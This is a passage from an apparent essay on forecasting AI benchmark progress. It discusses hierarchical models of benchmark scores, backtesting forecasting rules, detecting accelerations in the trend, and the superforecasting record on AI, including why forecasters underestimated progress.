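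Longjohn and colleagues used much weaker priors for their main analysis, which covered 16 image models on 19 tasks. They had only the published accuracies, so they simulated individual answers to match them. The hierarchical model estimated the best image model's average accuracy at 68.0% (interval 67.7% to 68.2%), and resampling gave the same estimate (interval 67.8% to 68.1%). Pooling barely changed the results because each task had at least 711 questions.

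Their method can't forecast a new model's accuracy, because it estimates each model's $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ without using data from the other models. For an untested model, their priors make every average accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely. A forecaster would need to add a level describing how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary between models.

HiBayES has more levels. In one example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer questions from four benchmarks, grouped into two domains, coding and reasoning. HiBayES pulls each benchmark's estimate toward its domain's estimate, each domain's toward the model's overall ability, and each model's toward the average of the two.

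A simpler example covers only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two accuracies.

This example also shows why a prior can be harmless for describing data but bad for forecasting. The half-normal prior on the spread between domains had a scale of 0.1, which gives less than a 1% chance of a spread above 0.3, yet the two domains differed by about 1.8 in log-odds. Each domain had more than a thousand answers, so the prior hardly affected their estimates. But a forecast for an untested third domain would depend directly on the spread, and its range would probably be much too narrow.

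Luettgau and colleagues also analysed 11,650 attempts by four AI systems at GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. Most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%. A version of their statistical model that allowed for this pattern scored better than one that didn't on a statistic that estimates accuracy on new data of the same kind. This comparison tests how well the statistical model describes these four systems. Their suggestions for future work include predicting an untested system's performance from earlier systems by the same developer or in the same family.

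### The joint model of nine agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues came closer to testing a forecast. They used 29,923 attempts by 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Their equation for the log-odds of success has terms for the benchmark, task, model and scaffold. It also has terms for combinations of these, which allow, for example, for a model being unusually good on one benchmark.

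Models' lasting differences had a spread of 0.78, and their benchmark-specific advantages had a spread of 0.52 (interval 0.12 to 0.80). At the central estimates, about 30% of the combined variance was specific to a benchmark, so someone forecasting performance on a new benchmark should carry over only part of a model's lead on an old one.

They checked this by ranking models on four benchmarks left out of the fit. Agreement averaged 0.79 using the hierarchical estimates and 0.46 using plain average scores, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The hierarchical estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons had only six or seven models and the fourth had 20. All four intervals for the improvement included zero.

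This test used new benchmarks, but the models already had scores. They also refitted the equation without each model in turn, using a quicker method, and the estimated spreads barely changed. They point out that this shows no single model determines the spreads, but doesn't show that the equation can predict an unseen model. None of these three studies tested the forecast that a developer needs before a release.

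Good rankings also don't guarantee good forecasts of whether a model will cross a threshold. A harder set of tasks can lower every model's score without changing the ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. On several benchmarks, the reliability of scores stayed close to zero no matter how many tasks they assumed.

### Groups with no data in common

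A hierarchical model can produce estimates even for groups that nobody has compared, so it's easy to overlook missing evidence. Hardy and colleagues warn that priors can stabilise such estimates but can't supply the missing comparison.

Suppose developer A runs its models only on its own cyber test, developer B runs its models only on a different one, and B's models score 6 points higher on average. B's models may be better, or B's test may be easier. If the forecaster assumes the same spread for developers as for tests, the hierarchical model will attribute 3 points to the developers and 3 to the tests. If the forecaster assumes a standard deviation of 4 points for developers and 2 for tests, it will attribute 4.8 points to the developers. Running each developer's models a thousand more times on the same tests would not change either split.

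Running some models on both tests solves this problem. In Hardy and colleagues' data, nine models appeared on all nine benchmarks. One scaffold covered eight of the benchmarks, and a second linked the ninth to the other eight.

A single model scored on both tests links them only weakly, because it may happen to suit one test better than the other. If benchmark-specific advantages have a spread of 0.52 in log-odds, or about 5 points on a test with a slope of 0.1, an estimate of the difference in difficulty from one shared model would have a standard error of about 7 points. Nine shared models would reduce that to about 2.5 points.

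## Backtesting the forecast and detecting a change in the trend

Forecasters can check their weighting with a backtest on models whose scores they already know. Pimpale and colleagues used one to compare ways of making the broad estimate, and forecasters can compare broad, narrow and weighted forecasts the same way.

### Comparing the three rules

1. Write down the three rules, including how to choose the analogues. "The developer's last three models" is a rule that anyone could apply without seeing the scores.
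2. Pick a past date and remove all scores published after it.
3. Forecast the next model using the trend alone, the analogues alone and the weighted average. Give each forecast as a full distribution.
4. Score the forecasts, move the date forward to include that model, and repeat.
5. Repeat the exercise with each family in turn left out when estimating τ and σ.

The last step matters because models from the same family are similar. If the forecaster leaves out only one model, the rest of its family still influences τ and σ, which makes the test too easy. The forecaster can calculate the family's offset from its earlier models, since their scores would have been available. In our invented case, leaving the family out of the estimate of τ lowers τ from 5 to 4.4 and the forecast from 165.4 to 165.0.

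To score a whole distribution, forecasters can use the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual result. For a bell curve with centre $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and an actual score of $y$, this is

$$\text{log score} = -\ln s - \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2} - 0.92$$

Higher is better. In our invented case, the three forecasts would get these scores if the new model scored 160 or 171:

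| Forecast | Model scores 160 | Model scores 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad (160 ± 7.8) | −2.97 | −3.97 |
| Narrow (168 ± 6.9) | −3.52 | −2.95 |
| Weighted (165.4 ± 6.6) | −3.14 | −3.17 |

The weighted forecast is not the best in either case, but it does reasonably well in both. The log score also penalises overconfidence heavily. A forecast of 160 with a standard deviation of only 2 would score −16.7 if the model reached 171.

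### A small backtest on real scores

Epoch AI publishes release dates and index scores for leading models, so we can try a simple version of the procedure. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 18 models set a new record. Here the broad rule fits a line to all the records so far, the narrow rule fits one to the last four, and the weighted rule averages the two forecasts equally. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the last 11 records, from Gemini 2.5 Pro onwards:

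| Rule | All 11 forecasts | Without Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Narrow | 1.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Weighted | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |

The broad rule's forecast was too low all 11 times, because its trend line included slow progress from before the first reasoning models. The weighted rule did best overall, but the narrow rule did best when we left out a single model. The broad rule was therefore the worst in this period, but we can't tell from the backtest which of the other two is better.

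The typical gap between records was only seven weeks, and the results change over a longer horizon. With data up to the end of February 2025, the broad line predicted 149 for June 2026 and the narrow line predicted 178. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, about midway between the two forecasts.

### How a backtest can mislead

Eleven forecasts are too few to distinguish between good rules. If the assumptions in our invented case were exactly right, it would take about 40 independent forecasts for the weighted rule's average log score to beat the broad rule's by two standard errors, and about 180 to beat the narrow rule's by the same margin. But real forecasts aren't independent, because a change in the trend affects every model released afterwards.

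Forecasters can also choose a rule with hindsight. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability, fitting each to earlier data and testing it on later data. On three of the measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models worked best. But a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known to do this, because OpenAI only released the first reasoning models that September. The same problem arises when someone chooses analogues after seeing which ones would have worked.

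Forecasters can easily overlook later revisions to scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an index score of 166, almost exactly what Epoch AI's trend predicted for September 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) later put it at 169. Epoch AI changed its scoring method between the two, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, so new test results may explain some of the difference. A forecaster should save a copy of the data at each date and, when scores change, recalculate both the trend and the new model's offset from it.

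Our small backtest doesn't meet this standard. It uses scores from September 2026 for models released as early as 2023, and Epoch AI's index didn't exist in early 2025. It also includes only models that set records, although a forecaster can't know in advance whether the next model will set one. Epoch AI checked its own analysis by repeating it with the main numbered releases from three developers, whether or not they set records. It also repeated the analysis with daily values to keep periods with many releases from counting for more.

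A bad forecast can look accurate on a saturated benchmark. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 170 scores 95% and one with a capability of 180 scores 98%. A forecast of 170 for a model that reaches 180 therefore misses the benchmark score by only 3 percentage points. Forecasters should leave saturated benchmarks out of the comparison, or score the forecasts on a benchmark that still separates the models.

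### The choice between two slopes in early 2025

Recent models are also a narrow reference class, and a growth rate estimated from a short period is noisy. If developers release models at a steady rate, halving the period makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large, because the forecaster has half as many models and those models span half as much time.

Forecasters faced this choice in early 2025. METR's time horizons had doubled about every 7 months over the long run, but Ho and colleagues note that METR had identified a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every 4 months. Over the 21 months to the end of 2026, horizons would grow 8-fold at the slower rate and 38-fold at the faster one. A growth rate halfway between the two would give about 17-fold growth.

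In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports often forecasting about halfway between the two trends because it was unclear whether the faster one would last. Progress then followed the faster trend. In August 2025, for example, Todd predicted that the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

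The difference between slopes explains only part of that error. Todd also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

These results don't show that shrinkage is a bad method. The weight on a recent slope follows the same formula as the weight on a family's offset:

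$$w = \frac{\tau_s^2}{\tau_s^2+\text{SE}^2}$$

Here $\tau_s$ is how much growth rates usually differ from one period to another, and SE is the standard error of the recent slope. Giving the recent slope half the weight is right if lasting changes in the growth rate are usually about as large as the noise in the recent estimate. If they are larger, the forecaster should give the recent slope more weight.

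One lasting change is weak evidence that the weight on the faster trend was too low. If Todd gave that trend a 50% chance of continuing, we would expect such a trend to continue half the time. If the same speed-up made several forecasts too low, they are not independent mistakes. Still, forecasters had a reason to give the faster trend more than an even chance. The speed-up had a plausible cause that was likely to continue, because developers had found a new way to train models and were spending more on it.

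Relying entirely on the recent slope could also have produced a bad forecast. On Epoch AI's index, the narrow line in our backtest was rising by 24 points a year at the end of February 2025, compared with 8 for the broad line. The actual rate since September 2024 has been about 14. The narrow line was too steep because the last four records included the switch to reasoning models. Epoch AI found that these models brought both a one-off jump and faster growth afterwards, and a line fitted to four models can't separate the two. Shrinking the slope would have helped on this index, but on METR's time horizons, even the 4-month doubling time proved too slow.

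I would therefore blame the assumed chance of a lasting change more than shrinkage itself, although one episode can't settle it.

### Detecting an acceleration

Ho and colleagues look for accelerations by fitting two connected straight lines to the capabilities of frontier models:

$$C(t) = \begin{cases} a + b_1 t & t \le c \\ a + b_1 c + b_2 (t-c) & t > c \end{cases}$$

The fit estimates the breakpoint, $c$, as well as the two slopes. If $b_2/b_1$ exceeds a set threshold, they count this as an acceleration.

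In the real data, the best breakpoint was April 2024. On the paper's original scale, capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards. Under the paper's formula for converting capability into time horizons, the doubling time fell from about 6.4 months to 3.3. The second slope was 1.95 times the first, so the acceleration narrowly missed the paper's threshold of 2.

The estimated size of the change depends on which models the analysis includes. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found that growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, but it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. When it split the models by type instead of date, it found growth of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

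A forecaster also needs to know how soon the method would detect a change. Ho and colleagues tested this by simulating benchmark scores in which progress suddenly sped up. When all models sped up and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Increasing the noise from half its usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

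However, the method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulations where growth was steady. The false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. An alarm can therefore raise a forecaster's probability of an acceleration to 50% only if it was at least 28% beforehand. The simulations also assume a single sudden change, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations may be more gradual.

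An acceleration in general capability may not apply to the skill that a forecaster cares about. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis found acceleration on three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Developers may not have trained models for such restricted conditions, but WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in the trend. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning. The success of many cyber attacks is also easy to check. Advice on laboratory work is much harder to check, so forecasters have less reason to assume that biological skills accelerated as much.

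### The late-2026 models

The same question came up again in spring 2026, when Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Claude Mythos Preview was a break from the faster trend that had begun in 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 provided a cleaner test in November, because Epoch AI had already published a trend based on data from 1 September.

That trend predicted a score of about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, for 9 November, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2. To calculate the interval, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and added the scatter of individual models around each line. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of the interval.

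Bogaart and colleagues describe Fable's score as higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. They mention that AI may be starting to speed up AI research, but caution that the score is "just one data point". If the trend hadn't changed, a model would score at or above the top of its interval about 5% of the time. But among ten independent models, at least one would do so about 40% of the time, and people pay most attention to the one that did. The change of scoring method adds about another point of uncertainty.

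### Allowing for a change in the trend

Forecasters can allow for changes by giving old data less weight. With a half-life of one year, for example, a model released a year ago counts half as much as a new one. Using the record-setting models up to the end of February 2025, different weightings give very different forecasts for June 2026, when the actual record was 162.5:

| Weighting | Growth, points a year | Forecast for June 2026 |
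|---|---|---|
| All records equally | 8.4 | 149 |
| Half-life of one year | 11.9 | 156 |
| Half-life of six months | 15.8 | 164 |
| Last four records only | 24.2 | 178 |

A half-life of six months would have worked well, but nobody could have known that at the time. A forecaster can choose the half-life by backtesting, but a short one will do better over a period with one large change, and a long one will do better over a steady period.

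Another approach is to forecast separately under "same trend" and "new trend", then combine the two distributions into a mixture, weighting each by the probability of its trend. A mixture suits cases where growth has either stayed the same or changed a lot, because it doesn't force the forecaster to treat a rate in between as the most likely.

In our invented case, the broad trend rises by 15 points a year. Suppose the rate may have doubled to 30 at the start of this year, after the predecessors came out. Eight months later, the new trend would be 10 points above the old one. The weighted forecast would then be 175.4 instead of 165.4, and the chance of exceeding the threshold of 175 would be 52% instead of 7%. If the forecaster gives the new trend a 30% chance, the overall chance is

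$$0.7 \times 7.3\% + 0.3 \times 52.4\% \approx 21\%$$

If the forecaster instead averaged the two centres and kept the original spread of 6.6 points, the chance of exceeding the threshold would come out too low:

| Chance of a new trend | Centre of the forecast | Chance of exceeding 175, mixture | Chance of exceeding 175, single bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 166.4 | 12% | 10% |
| 30% | 168.4 | 21% | 16% |
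| 50% | 170.4 | 30% | 24% |

A halfway forecast can therefore have a sensible centre and still understate the danger.

The forecaster can update the mixture when other models come out. Suppose another developer releases a model four months into the year, and it scores 163. The old trend predicts 155 and the new one predicts 160, each with a standard deviation of 7.8 because the forecaster has no close analogues. A score of 163 is about 1.6 times as likely under the new trend, so the chance of a new trend rises from 30% to 40%, and the chance that our model exceeds 175 rises from 21% to 25%. If three developers each released a model that scored 163 at that time, the chance of a new trend would rise to 62%. One high score changes the forecast only a little because the old trend can also produce an unusually good model.

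The starting probability is hard to set. Epoch AI's extended index shows one clear change in about four years, which suggests roughly a one-in-four chance per year. But a single case is compatible with rates from less than one change a century to more than one a year. As with the prior on τ, the forecaster should publish results for several starting probabilities.

A forecaster who can't say what kind of change to expect can allow for surprises by using a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve, such as Student's t. With four degrees of freedom and the same scale of 6.6, the chance of exceeding 175 in our invented case rises from 7% to 11%, and the chance of exceeding 185 rises from about 0.15% to 2%. The heavier tails also make a very low score more likely. If the main worry is an acceleration, the mixture is better because it adds the extra probability to high scores.

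## What the superforecasting record shows about using base rates

Forecasters need judgement to set some of the numbers in these calculations, such as the chance that a trend has changed. Researchers study that kind of judgement in tournaments where people give probabilities for hundreds of events and the organisers later score their accuracy. People selected for the best results are called superforecasters, and they have a reputation for starting from base rates.

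### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters take the outside view when they start from how often an event happened in a class of similar cases, and the inside view when they start from the details of the case itself. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster took the inside view, reasoning that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another started to take the outside view by noting that the last such launch was in 2017.

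A forecaster who takes the outside view still has to choose a reference class. For example, North Korea tested several medium-range missiles in 2017 and none in the following year and a half. Counting from the start of 2017 gives a substantial launch rate, while counting from the start of 2018 gives a rate of zero.

In our invented case, the trend's 160 and the family's 168 are both outside views, since each comes from past models. An inside view would start from what the developer did differently this time, such as extra training in computer security. Evidence that the outside view works therefore supports using base rates, but it doesn't show whether a broad or narrow one is better.

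### The training experiments

The Good Judgment Project was a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. From 2011 to 2015, it randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of less than an hour and others to no training. The course taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. In the first year, a third group took a course on scenarios instead.

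The project measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the stated probabilities. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Year and course | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
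| 3, combined with politics | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, combined with politics | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Because the project assigned the courses at random, training probably caused most of this improvement. The analysis covered only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, though, so it could be slightly off if training affected who attempted that many.

The experiment doesn't show that base rates caused the improvement, because the probability course taught several things at once. The closest to a direct test is the first-year comparison between that course and the scenario course, which helped just as much. The scenario course asked people to examine their assumptions, identify the main causes and imagine the best and worst outcomes, which is mostly inside-view work. But each group had just over a hundred people, so the experiment could have missed a difference between the courses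 about half as large as the effect of training.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. They ticked "comparison classes" for 580 of 6,714 explanations, about one in twelve. Forecasts with that box ticked had an average error of 0.17 on a scale that adjusts for each question's difficulty, compared with 0.37 when trained forecasters ticked no box and 0.49 in the untrained group.

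Forecasters chose which boxes to tick, however, and people who choose to look for a comparison class may be better forecasters anyway. Such figures can be misleading. For example, forecasts marked "post-mortem" had an average error of 1.04, probably because people tend to write post-mortems after they have got something wrong.

### What forecasters wrote

Karvetski and colleagues call the 2016 results by Chang and colleagues, who ran the training experiments, "far from decisive" because the results relied on people's own reports. Karvetski and colleagues instead examined forecasters' written explanations. Using 200 explanations, half of which contained a comparison class, they trained a program to detect comparison classes from words such as "average", "past" and "year". Its scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings, so it was useful but often wrong. They also used an existing program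 to measure how far forecasters weighed opposing points of view in each explanation.

| | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts analysed | 27,507 | 69,263 |
| Correlation of accuracy with comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of accuracy with weighing opposing views | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Forecasters who used comparison classes more tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was weak. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, and one of 0.32 for about 10%. In the project's fourth year, the program's scores predicted accuracy better than the ticked boxes did (0.33 against 0.15).

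Part of the correlation reflects effort. In the 2019 data, forecasts with longer explanations were more accurate, and those explanations were much more likely to score highly for comparison classes. Holding length constant reduces the correlation from 0.18 to about 0.14. The project's data also mix trained and untrained people, some working alone and some in teams. Training and teamwork both raised accuracy and made comparison classes more common, which would produce a correlation even if comparison classes did nothing to improve accuracy.

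Most of the benefit of training probably came from something other than comparison classes. Training improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. It raised the program's estimate of the chance that an explanation contained a comparison class by about 2 percentage points, or by 3 to 4 if we count the effect of writing longer explanations. For comparison classes to account for the whole benefit, each extra one would have had to improve a forecast by about 2.5 standard deviations, which is implausible. This calculation is rough, because the program misses some comparison classes and people may think of a base rate without writing it down.

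Superforecasters were even more accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations beyond the effects of training and teamwork. The project chose them for their past results and put them in teams with one another, so this figure combines the effects of talent, motivation and good colleagues. Their explanations contained only slightly more comparison classes than those of other trained teams. They stood out more for quoting sources and weighing opposing views.

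### The record on AI

The first large test on AI was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened with AI:

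| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. But both overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

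The institute also compared the participants with two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't beat the extended trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison also doesn't separate out the AI questions.

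The gap between forecast and outcome was especially striking in biology. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected forecasts of when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the biosecurity experts expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it before the study came out.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI since 2025. Todd, who is on the panel, scored some of its forecasts in October 2026:

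| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Well below 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

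The revenue forecast comes from the superforecasters, and the others describe what most of the panel expected. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. But forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

Todd scored only a selection of questions, and one of the benchmarks changed in the meantime. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable. The update doesn't explain why the forecasts were too low, because the best score on the old version passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 a year early.

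Specialists also underestimated the pace of progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027.

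The scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, erred in the other direction. When the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in February 2026, it found measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July it had raised the figure to about 75%. At that pace, progress the scenario expected in 12 months would take 16 months.

The average hides large differences between measures. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the project's numerical model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the project originally published, which contained an error.

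A detailed scenario like this relies more on the inside view than a tournament forecast usually does, and this one came closer to events than most of the LEAP panel did. But it describes its writers' single most likely future, which was earlier than their median forecast, so we can't score it as a median. The writers also chose to publish a scenario because they expected fast progress, so one success in a period of fast progress doesn't show that scenarios are generally more accurate.

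### Whether broad base rates caused the underestimates

Superforecasters are known for using base rates, and they underestimated AI. Broad base rates could explain this error only if the forecasters relied on broad trends and those trends pointed too low.

In our small backtest on Epoch AI's index, the broad trend's forecasts were too low all eleven times. But we have less evidence that the tournament's forecasters relied on such trends. One question was how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024, 2030 and 2050. Teams with low forecasts argued that costs had been stable at about $10 million for a few years, that growth couldn't continue for long and that big companies were cutting spending.

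The first of these arguments uses a short recent period as the reference class, and the other two are inside-view reasons to expect the long-run trend to stop. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending on training would grow by about 6% to 11% a year, while one model of AI progress from the period used 34% to 91%. Relying more on the broad trend would have raised the forecasts on this question. But these arguments were for low forecasts on a single question, so they may not represent how people forecast benchmark scores.

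Old data explain some of the tournament's errors. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Progress on Epoch AI's index later sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15. Extending the old rate from 2022 would have given a forecast roughly 6 to 9 points too low for July 2025, depending on when progress sped up. But LEAP's forecasters started in 2025, after the first reasoning models, and they also underestimated progress.

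*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes a forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU in which the scores after one year were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. Those results were available before the 2022 tournament closed, but its participants still underestimated scores on the same two benchmarks. A forecaster who treated past AI forecasts as a reference class would have raised their predictions.

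Using the wrong scale can produce an underestimate even if the growth rate is right. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1, the best model scores 5%, and capability rises by a steady 15 points a year. A forecaster sees the first year's gain and expects the same gain in percentage points every year:

| Year | Actual score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | |
| 1 | 19% | |
| 2 | 51% | 33% |
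| 3 | 83% | 47% |

This forecaster uses the right reference class and the trend never changes, but the forecast is still 36 points too low by the third year. Todd reports forecasting more accurately after correcting this mistake and after he stopped splitting the difference between the long-run and recent trends. Using the wrong scale can't have caused the errors in forecasts of time horizons made on a logarithmic scale, or in forecasts of when AI would solve a famous problem.

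Superforecasters' lack of subject knowledge could explain why they gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. But experts were further off than superforecasters on climate technology. Experts may expect faster progress in every technology, which would make their forecasts more accurate than superforecasters' only when progress is fast.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every topic studied. The experts in the biological-risk study knew a great deal about biology but still expected AI to take years longer than it did. Knowing how hard a test is for people may not help much in predicting when AI will pass it.

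Finally, the four AI results in the tournament may provide little more evidence than one result would. For each outcome, the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters' probability is between about 2 and 4, which measures how strongly that result favours the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. If all four outcomes followed from language models improving faster than expected, the combined evidence would be closer to a single ratio of 2 to 4. The second case is probably nearer the truth, because the same models drove progress on all the benchmarks.

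LEAP's questions also share a cause, and its panel members disagreed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, although the median forecast was low. They disagreed this much despite having similar training and access to the same past data.

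The record therefore gives little reason to abandon broad base rates, although it is evidence against using a long-run growth rate without checking whether growth has recently changed. Forecasters erred more clearly when they extended a level or a percentage even though the quantity was growing exponentially, and when they assumed without much evidence that growth was about to stop.

Researchers could test how the choice of base rate affects accuracy by giving forecasters the same question about an upcoming model and randomly telling them to start from the long-run trend, the recent trend, close analogues or nothing in particular. Such experiments have become much cheaper because AI can now do the forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Researchers could run an AI forecaster hundreds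 of times with each starting point, as long as the questions were about events after its training data ended. But Alexander notes that we still need to learn how AI forecasters' accuracy declines on less traditional questions. The results also might not apply to people.

### Averaging several classes

Forecasters can also start from several reference classes instead of looking for the right one. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro, which no country had done by 2015. An exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each class gives a different base rate, and the differences show how much the forecast depends on the choice of class.

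Averaging helps for the same reason that the median of the tournament's forecasts beat its individual members. Some errors point in opposite directions and partly cancel. In fact, for any set of estimates,

$$\text{squared error of the average} = \text{average squared error} - \text{variance of the estimates}$$

In our invented case, a forecaster might use the line for all models (160), the line for leading models (170) and the family (168), which average 166. If the new model scores 175, the three estimates miss by 15, 5 and 7 points, so their average squared error is about 100. The average misses by 9 points, so its squared error is 81, which is lower by about 19, the variance of the estimates. The squared error of the average is never higher than the expected squared error of a class picked at random, but here the average does worse than two of the three classes.

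Averaging helps less when the classes share more of their errors. If three classes each have a typical error of 8 points, their average has a typical error of 4.6 points when the errors are independent, 6.5 when their correlation is 0.5, and 7.7 when it is 0.9. Reference classes for AI models overlap heavily. In our case, the class of all models includes the leading models, which include the three predecessors. If progress speeds up everywhere, all three estimates and their average will be too low.

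For this reason, it helps to include reference classes that could fail in different ways, such as the long-run trend, the most recent trend, a rival developer's latest model and the record of past forecasts about AI. A forecaster who can't tell which class is more reliable can weight them equally, but the shrinkage weights are better when good estimates of σ and τ are available.

Accurate forecasters were more likely to weigh opposing views in their written explanations, which gives some support for using several reference classes. But this is only a correlation, and the program that measured it didn't count reference classes.

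### When no class seems close enough

Some questions about AI may have no useful reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue this about human extinction caused by AI. They place forecasts on a spectrum by how closely the event resembles past ones, starting with a coin toss, which closely resembles earlier tosses. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data is used, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to forecast, and they consider extinction from AI too unlike anything in the past.

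They consider the proposed reference classes, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also reject mathematical models of the risk. We can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike because thousands of small strikes show how frequency falls with size, but we have no such relationship for AI.

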